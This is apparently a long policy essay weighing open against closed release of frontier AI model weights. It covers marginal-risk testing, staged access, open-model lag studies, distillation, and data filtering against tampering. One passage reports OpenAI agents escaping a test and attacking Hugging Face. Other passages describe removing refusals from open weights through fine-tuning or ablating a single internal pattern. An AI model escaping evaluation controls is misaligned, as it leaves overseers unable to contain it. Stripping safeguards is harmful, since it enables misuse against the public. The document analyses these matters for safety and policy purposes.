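- A safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one.
- Someone unscrupulous has enough hardware to use what the careful researchers publish.

Alexander based the first premise partly on evolution, which took about 20 million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach people with nuclear weapons. He guessed that once researchers understood a few basic principles, they could get from cow-level to human-level AI mostly by using a bigger computer.

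If AI improves gradually instead, developers can find faults in weak versions before they build strong ones, and no single careless developer decides the outcome for everyone. Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. So far AI has advanced quickly but in steps, and OpenAI took more than seven years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-6. Progress could still become sudden, though. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that using AI to build better AI had begun to shorten the time between generations.

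If safe AI is no harder to build than unsafe AI, Dr. Amoral gains nothing by skipping the tests, and the argument about accidents fails. But secrecy might still be wise. Alexander conceded that if AI leaps ahead and remains obedient, a villain could overpower a government, so "we shouldn't be giving him all our research". Altman feared control by a single owner, which would also be most dangerous in that world. Anyone choosing between openness and secrecy there has to weigh misuse by a villain against misuse by a single owner.

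Control has proved difficult so far. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight, this was the first verifiable case of a major lab losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. The incident supports Alexander's second premise, but OpenAI keeps its best models closed, so it also shows that keeping models closed doesn't ensure that a lab can control them.

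The third premise was the easiest to dispute in 2015. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. If he was right, a careless hobbyist could do little with published research, although a careless company or government could still use it. Hardware is less of a barrier when a lab publishes weights, because the lab has already done the training, which is the most expensive part. Anyone who downloads the weights needs only enough computing power to run them, but would still need far more to train a stronger successor.

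Alexander also thought the benefits of openness were small. Microsoft had once seemed likely to control computing through Windows, he wrote, but then Apple and Google outcompeted it. He added that the government could regulate or break up a company that gained too much power through AI. This assumes the government would act in time and wouldn't abuse the technology itself. Alexander could accept those risks because he was comparing them with human extinction. A reader who thinks a runaway AI is very unlikely has much less reason to accept them.

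### Bostrom on races between developers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had influenced Alexander, studied the question more systematically in 2017. His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* deals mainly with labs that publish their code, algorithms and ideas. Bostrom expected this openness to do good in the near term, since more people could use the technology at little cost. He worried about the last stage of a race to build superhuman AI.

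If every developer knows the same methods, they differ only in computing power and data, so the leader is less far ahead. Bostrom considered a developer that needs six more months to make a finished AI safe. With a two-year lead it could take the six months, but with a one-month lead it would fall behind someone less careful if it waited. The same problem arises if a safe AI works more slowly than an unsafe one, because only a developer with a comfortable lead can use the slower system and stay ahead.

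More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will take the risk of skipping safety work. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of skipping it. The chance that at least one does is then about 23% with five developers near the front and about 92% with fifty.

Bostrom credited openness with making it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself and with letting outsiders work on safety. He thought outsiders might be especially useful because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, which they can measure every day. On balance, he judged that openness about code and science was dangerous in the long run because it tightened competition, but he called his conclusions tentative. He recommended that labs share their safety techniques, goals and plans. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, had also asked which aspects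 of AI research to open and which to close.

A lab could avoid some of the danger by starting open and closing later, as OpenAI did. Bostrom thought this would do little harm, since early research would probably spread anyway before the race reached its final stage. But he recognized that it would defeat one of the main purposes of openness, because a policy that a lab can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". OpenAI's release of its early research gave the public no guarantee that it would share its later models.

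The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* used Alexander's and Bostrom's arguments against OpenAI. It argued that OpenAI had made the race more dangerous by becoming a serious competitor to DeepMind, and that its published results could help create more competitors with less interest in safety. Only the second complaint is about openness, since a completely secret OpenAI would also have put pressure on DeepMind.

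The argument about races is also weaker when the race is already close. If competitors can match a leading model within months, through their own research or by distilling it, keeping its methods secret gains the leader only those months. That may or may not be enough time for Bostrom's six months of safety work.

### What a developer loses by publishing weights

Alexander and Bostrom wrote mostly about published research. The current case against open weights doesn't depend on a hard takeoff. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, see what people do with them or stop anyone from using them.

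A lab that releases a model's weights can't rely on the model's refusals to prevent misuse. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites research showing that refusals depend largely on a single pattern in the numbers a model computes while it works on a request. Someone who has the weights can remove that pattern, and the model will then answer requests it used to refuse. Other researchers found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has no reason to exaggerate the problem, because it publishes open-weight models itself.

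Thinking Machines points out that researchers could discover these weaknesses only because the weights were open. The discovery helps people who want to build better safeguards, but it also shows everyone else how to remove the current ones.

The developer of a closed model can correct its mistakes after release. With open weights, it has to foresee every serious misuse beforehand.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws the strictest conclusion in *AI #179 Part 2*, under the heading "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He argues that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anybody upload any open model, whatever the government decides about it. He is right that an exemption for open models would need a limit in case one of them turned out to be catastrophic. But this rules out only an unconditional exemption, and doesn't show that today's open frontier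 models are dangerous enough to stop.

### Amodei's July 2026 statement

Amodei has become the best-known critic of open weights, though his position is milder than his opponents often suggest. In July 2026 American officials were discussing action against Chinese AI labs. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the White House could sanction them, and a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to build Kimi K3. After Anthropic declined to sign the open letter defending open weights, some people accused it of wanting a ban.

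Amodei answered on July 27 in a statement published by Anthropic, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them.

He mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thought public weights didn't affect this danger, because the most dangerous model might be one a lab trained in secret for the Chinese army.

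His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious faults. Here he did think open weights could be riskier, because it is hard to put safeguards on them or monitor their use. But he opposed banning American businesses from using them, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning such attacks.

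He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

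Amodei agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave the example of a virus that someone could quickly turn into a weapon but that would take years to defend against. He wanted tests to settle the matter.

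Amodei didn't say what should happen to a model that fails the tests. If its developer is barred from releasing it, the tests could affect open models much more than closed ones. A model that can help design a dangerous virus might be acceptable behind an API with good filters but not as a download. He can therefore oppose a ban on all open-weight models and still support rules that would stop many of the strongest open releases.

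He acknowledged that the tests would also have to be global, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to them. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, because China would suffer from an engineered pandemic too. Without that agreement, American tests would stop only American labs from publishing a dangerous model.

### The conflict of interest

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so both gain if the government hinders open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said the resulting rules could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the biggest companies by making it harder for others to release competing models.

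After OpenAI and Google signed the open letter, Anthropic was alone in defending a business model that all three companies still depend on, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

AI Central's *Cui Bono* found that Amodei's proposals closely fit Anthropic's interests. Restricting chips and distillation would protect the money the company spends on training. An article in Just Security, a site about national security law, objected to using national security powers to settle an American company's intellectual property complaint. It said the company should take such a complaint to the International Trade Commission, which investigates unfair imports.

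A danger can be real even if a company has a motive to exaggerate it. A burglar alarm company has a reason to exaggerate the risk of burglary, but people can check the crime figures. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but accepted that restrictions might favour large AI companies and wouldn't keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers.

Supporters of open weights also have financial interests. In July 2026, Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, attacked the way closed labs charge for their models. According to AI Central, Palantir was at the same time expanding a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for government agencies. Dismissing arguments because of financial interest would rule out most of the arguments on both sides.

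Because of the conflict of interest, a lab's own account of how dangerous its models are deserves less weight than a test that outsiders have run or can repeat. It also helps to see whether a company supports rules that would burden it. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a safety bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules, according to Axios. OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but only to a limited extent, because a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor.

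Even an honest lab shouldn't necessarily decide alone whether to release a model. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) discusses Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos because of the model's hacking skills. Hatheway notes that people saw the decision as an attempt to be responsible, but that it left the public relying on the discretion of a few executives. A different chief executive might have released the model.

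### Judging each release by its marginal risk

Between opening everything and closing everything, a developer or regulator can decide model by model. The usual test is marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and other tools already allow:

*marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if it doesn't*

People who list the bad things a model could do often forget to subtract the harm people could do without it. Many open models can already write a convincing phishing email, so releasing one more that can do so adds almost no risk. Releasing a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems would add a lot of risk if no other downloadable model could do the same.

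In practice, an evaluator has to work through roughly these steps:

1. Choose a threat and an attacker, such as a criminal with some programming experience who wants to break into a hospital's network.
2. Find out how far that attacker can get with the tools already available.
3. Remove the new model's safeguards, since an attacker would, and find out how far the same person can get with its help.
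4. Consider whether the release would also make an existing ability cheaper or easier for more people to use.
5. Weigh the difference against the benefits of release.

Thinking Machines went through a similar process with Inkling, the open-weight model it released in July 2026, and with a smaller version. It tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking, whether they would help with harmful requests, and how they handled harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. It also gave four outside organisations early access. Among these, FAR.AI checked whether the models would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for signs that they would deceive people or sabotage their work.

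The company then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions could give attackers no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models could, so the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

This assessment is more careful than just checking whether a model refuses bad requests. But the company chose the testers, and its post says the results were similar to those of other open-weight models without giving the scores. The conclusion also isn't very surprising, since Inkling was not a frontier model, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last phase of its training used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

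The test's biggest weakness is that every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose each new model makes a certain attack 5% more likely to succeed than the last. No single developer has added much, but after ten releases the attack is 63% more likely to succeed than at the start. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline from several years ago, but then it would blame the tenth developer for risks that the first nine created.

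The estimated risk of an open release also depends on which existing tools evaluators compare the model with. If they include closed models, they may overstate what an attacker can already do, because the developers of those models can block him. But comparing it only with open models will always make the first lab to openly release a frontier model look reckless.

### Staged release and vetted access

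Conditional release is meant to provide some of the benefits of openness before anyone is sure that full release is safe. The oldest proposal is staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2. Thinking Machines suggests starting with API access for a limited group, then offering monitored access to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. An intermediate step is to let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers.

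The early stages give defenders time. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before the public could use the model. Software companies similarly ask researchers who find a flaw to keep it secret until a patch is ready.

Thinking Machines admits that it doesn't yet know what evidence should justify moving from one stage of release to the next. A monitored stage can also mislead, because people behave differently when the provider is watching and the safeguards are on. The right delay is hard to choose, too. The Manhattan Institute cites a British government estimate that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by only four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. If an American lab waits much longer than that, attackers may already have an equally capable model. But for biological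 attacks, a few months may be far too short.

A lab could also give the weights only to approved researchers. Özcan and colleagues compare this with UK Biobank and the American database dbGaP, which share sensitive health and genetic data with vetted researchers. Scientists could then study a model's internals without the lab releasing the model to everyone.

But a single leak can turn restricted access into an open release, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model without getting a copy. These are safer, but somebody has to pay for them, and the developer may still decide who gets access and which experiments they can run.

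Labs could also help researchers by giving them a smaller model. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring frontier labs to do this by law. Researchers could study how a lab's methods work without the full model's dangerous abilities becoming public. But some faults may appear only in the large version, and those could be the ones that matter most.

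### Capability thresholds and *Beyond the Binary*

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, above which stricter conditions apply to a model's release. For instance, a rule could require vetted access for any model that gives a biology student significant help with making a dangerous virus, and let developers publish the rest. Developers would know the rules before they spent money on training, and small models would not face the stricter conditions.

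It is hard to agree on which models are too dangerous to release openly, and to get anyone to enforce that limit. Özcan and colleagues describe a mismatch from 2025, when Anthropic had warned that its closed Opus 4 model might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while anyone could download DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher on general tests. Those tests don't measure a model's ability to help make weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous in that respect, but nobody could tell without a common test.

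Another article in Just Security proposes American testing standards that would apply equally to open and closed models, and to domestic and foreign ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is the natural body to write them, but it cannot make them binding. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar problem in a plan for mandatory tests by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline.

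The American government's actual system is weaker still. Its voluntary tests leave out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework behind the tests explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* adds that the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check exactly what it covers.

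In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues combine thresholds with staged release and vetted access. Under their plan, most models could stay open. Scientifically valuable models above the danger threshold would go only to verified researchers, and the most dangerous models might never become public. They want government safety institutes to develop the tests with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry.

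Özcan and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, who should open a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be managed. This is stricter than the marginal-risk test as Thinking Machines used it. If testers had only two weeks to examine a model and found no extra danger, the developer would probably release it under the marginal-risk test, whereas Özcan and colleagues would want more evidence first.

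Their approach would prevent more harm if the tests often miss dangers, but it would also withhold some harmless models, because nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous use. They acknowledge that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models when they wrote, but warn against treating this as evidence of safety. Their plan also depends on standards that don't exist yet and on cooperation between countries that disagree about AI, and a lab that prefers to publish its models could ignore it.

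### Antitrust protection in return for open models

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute propose giving closed labs antitrust protection in return for regularly releasing open-weight models that have passed independent tests. The proposal is unusual because it gives these labs a reason to release some models openly.

The labs have good reason to want protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models until they had done more safety work, a court might treat the agreement as two competitors limiting supply. Holland & Knight concludes that existing exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, would only partly protect them.

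But the same protection could help the labs keep competitors out. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can pass it. A standard that sounds reasonable might require tests that only the richest labs can afford.

The labs would also have a reason to want their own models to fail a safety evaluation. According to the Manhattan Institute, they don't open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Under the trade, a lab could accept the legal protection and then argue that its model was too dangerous to publish. Gupta and his colleagues rely on independent evaluators to settle such questions, but such evaluators are scarce. Hatheway points out that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the labs that build them.

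## Whether closing frontier models reduces danger

A lab that keeps a dangerous model's weights private makes attackers wait until an open-weight model can do the same things. The wait may be short, and the private model may add little to what attackers can already do. A closed lab can also lose control of its model. Researchers have measured some of this since 2025, though often on models that newer ones have surpassed.

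### How many months closure buys

The usual way to estimate the wait is to see how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number, and calculated the lag in three steps:

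1. For each day, take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. Find the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than it.
3. Count the days between the two dates, and average the results over the whole period.

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 and came out on April 20, 2026. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, which scored 150, but trailed Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached 153.5 on November 18, 2025. By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind Gemini 3 Pro at release.

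Epoch's estimate of the average lag is shorter because Epoch allows for noise in test scores in the open model's favor. It recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

Epoch gives two reasons why even this estimate may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their strongest models, and a model that nobody outside the lab has tested can't be counted as part of the frontier.

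The difference in ability can also be large even when the lag is short. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. That matched a GPT model only 3.4 months older, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. If some dangerous ability appears only in models that score above 55, people with GLM-5.2 don't have access to it.

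The newsletter Interconnects questions how well the Artificial Analysis index represents the frontier. But it predicts that open models will stay close behind in coding, because developers can train them on public code and automatically check whether a program works. Those advantages probably help with some kinds of hacking too.

### The lag in hacking ability

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer networks, because general scores don't show this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

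The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

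AISI also tested whether the models could plan and carry out a whole attack alone on simulated company networks. One attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

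AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no defenders who might notice an intruder, so a model that succeeds there could still fail against a well-run company. However, AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

A model's price may matter to attackers as much as its ability. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal who can afford one attempt with the best model could make about 70 with V4-Pro, though this helps only with attacks that V4-Pro can carry out.

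Later estimates show no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates a lag of 5.7 months for the older GLM-5.

| Ability | Models compared | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
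| General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The gap in hacking may have grown between summer and autumn, but the last two rows can't be used to confirm this because the two institutes use different tests. When AISI tested the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it saw some of the largest jumps it had ever measured. It warned that its lag figures couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would make similar jumps.

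American officials emphasise how much weaker open-weight models are than closed ones more than how many months they lag behind. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

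### What defenders can do with the time

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders who can already use the best closed models. How much they can do in four to seven months depends on what they are defending. A browser maker can find and fix many flaws in that time, but a hospital with old equipment may not even manage to install existing fixes.

Fixing a security flaw can help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can appear there before users receive the update, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and that the victim would have had to click only once. Someone with an open-weight model can therefore do serious damage before the update arrives, even if the model is less capable than the best closed models.

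The lag between closed and open-weight models is also only a rough measure of how long closure delays attackers. If OpenAI published the weights of its latest model tomorrow, attackers would have them months before an open-weight lab caught up, so the lag is a reasonable estimate for a single model. But other labs could build on the published weights too, and their next models would probably come sooner. Closure would delay attackers longer if the Chinese labs that now publish the weights of their best models stopped doing so.

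### Distillation

Closed models can also help their rivals catch up. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of secretly training on the outputs of its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

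| Lab | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the lab was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |

According to Anthropic, the labs sent their requests through resellers, which spread them over many accounts so that a new account could replace any that Anthropic closed. A single request looked ordinary, but tens of thousands of similar requests aimed at the same narrow skill revealed the campaigns.

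Anthropic said it had identified each lab with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

These details make the accusation more credible than a general complaint, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. TechInformed reported that none of the three labs had responded by publication. Anthropic also used the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it already supported.

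The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the labs gained. Anthropic wrote that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it published no comparison of a model trained with Claude's outputs and one trained without them. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, yet it makes some of the strongest open models. It may have needed little from Claude, or a small number of well-chosen answers may have helped it a lot. The practice isn't limited to Chinese labs. Musk has testified that xAI partly distilled other companies' models to make Grok.

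If distillation works as well as Anthropic fears, others can use an API to copy some of the capabilities that closed weights protect. The copy may not refuse requests that the original refused, and once its developer publishes the weights, anyone can use it. A lab could prevent this by selling access to fewer customers, but it would lose revenue and the public would lose a useful product.

Distillation probably copies some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 falls so far behind on the hardest attacks. A rival can collect millions of Claude's answers to everyday coding questions, but far fewer examples of skilled hacking, which Anthropic tries to block. If that explanation is right, keeping a model closed would stop rivals from copying its most dangerous abilities for longer than general test scores imply.

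### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

A long lag matters little if the newest model wouldn't help attackers much. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous attackers could make the model. Earlier developers had mostly checked whether their open-weight models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the model as released, not what an attacker can turn it into.

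OpenAI's researchers therefore tested what a skilled attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b. They assumed a team that couldn't build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on computing power to modify one. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they made a version that almost never refused requests, then trained it further in biology and in hacking. OpenAI did not release these versions.

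Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The comparison with open models is a version of the marginal-risk test, since people could already download those models. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon.

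In biology, the extra training helped considerably:

- On OpenAI's own four tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others.
- On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with web access.
- It still couldn't find mistakes in laboratory procedures as well as human experts.

The training made almost no difference to hacking performance. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon, problems that had little to do with security.

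OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the modified model didn't reach "High" in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available to the public.

OpenAI was evaluating a product it wanted to release, but its researchers made several choices that worked against that interest. They assumed an attacker with a large budget and OpenAI's best methods. They also didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

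Other choices by Wallace and colleagues may have hidden some of the danger. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The hacking practice set contained 264 competition puzzles and no newly discovered flaws in real software. They also didn't try restoring the dangerous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

The study is a good argument for releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, but it doesn't justify opening the frontier models of late 2026. gpt-oss scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, 11 points below Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download eight months later. The study's finding on hacking is the most outdated. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models of the time were well below expert hackers, but OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, one level above "High".

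### Novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about viruses is much easier than growing one. A randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested whether AI helps beginners with the physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet.

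Four people in the AI group (about 5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. AI gave no dramatic help, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

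The trial is better evidence of real danger than a written test, because many beginners fail at handling equipment and keeping cells alive. But the participants were novices, and AI might help trained biologists either more or less than it helped them. The trial also measured the effect of having AI at all, not the effect of publishing weights. The models dated from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has used 2026 models, so nobody knows whether the modest advantage has grown.

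### Whether safeguards survive release

If developers could build safeguards that nobody could remove, they could publish a model's weights with much less risk. Today's usual safeguards are far from meeting that standard. People can remove a model's refusals with further training, and AISI's testers found that safeguards barely hindered them when they used recent open-weight models for hacking tasks. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks.

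A more promising approach is to leave the dangerous material out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text, and for the others they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

The filters flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. The strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training text. A milder version passed some of them to a second program, which could keep a harmless article that mentioned pathogens. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

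The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. On one type of question they did no better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues used questions that are related to weapons but not themselves dangerous, so they could publish their models without releasing anything harmful.

The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly wore away the other safeguards they tested.

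Ten thousand steps is less protection than it sounds, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think an attacker would have more trouble collecting good training material than running the steps. The harmless collection they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and a truly dangerous one would need rarer expertise.

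Filtering also left some dangers in place:

- A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, such as a scientific paper it found through a search tool.
- A second kind of safeguard reduced that problem, but no combination of defences held when the researchers combined further training with supplied documents.
- Filtering seems to work for precise facts. It doesn't reliably stop a model from being abusive or from trying to help with harmful requests.

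It is also unclear how well the method works for hacking, because attackers and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill even without the cybersecurity data.

Lightly filtering a model's training data may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology collections when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that cut, and found no clear difference in their biology performance. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier labs do some basic filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had described precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

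### What later work on filtering adds

Researchers have since tried to make filtering more precise and harder to undo. Deleting whole documents wastes good text, because useful articles often contain a few unwanted words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filters individual tokens instead. Filtering also appears to be more effective in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering weakened the unwanted ability more in the larger ones.

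In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the text and also pushed the model away from the unwanted knowledge throughout its original training. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. To restore the knowledge in a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone.

That would make an attack much more expensive if the result holds for large models. But frontier models can have a thousand times as many parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works at that size. The experiment also suggests that such protection could make a model less useful. A hospital needs a model that can easily learn medicine, so a developer would have to suppress knowledge of weapons without suppressing related medical knowledge.

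Researchers also disagree about why filtered models resist tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing knowledge can't fully explain the *Deep Ignorance* results, because the arrangement of a model's weights also affects how fast it relearns. A developer therefore can't promise that a model is safe just because its training data excluded dangerous texts.

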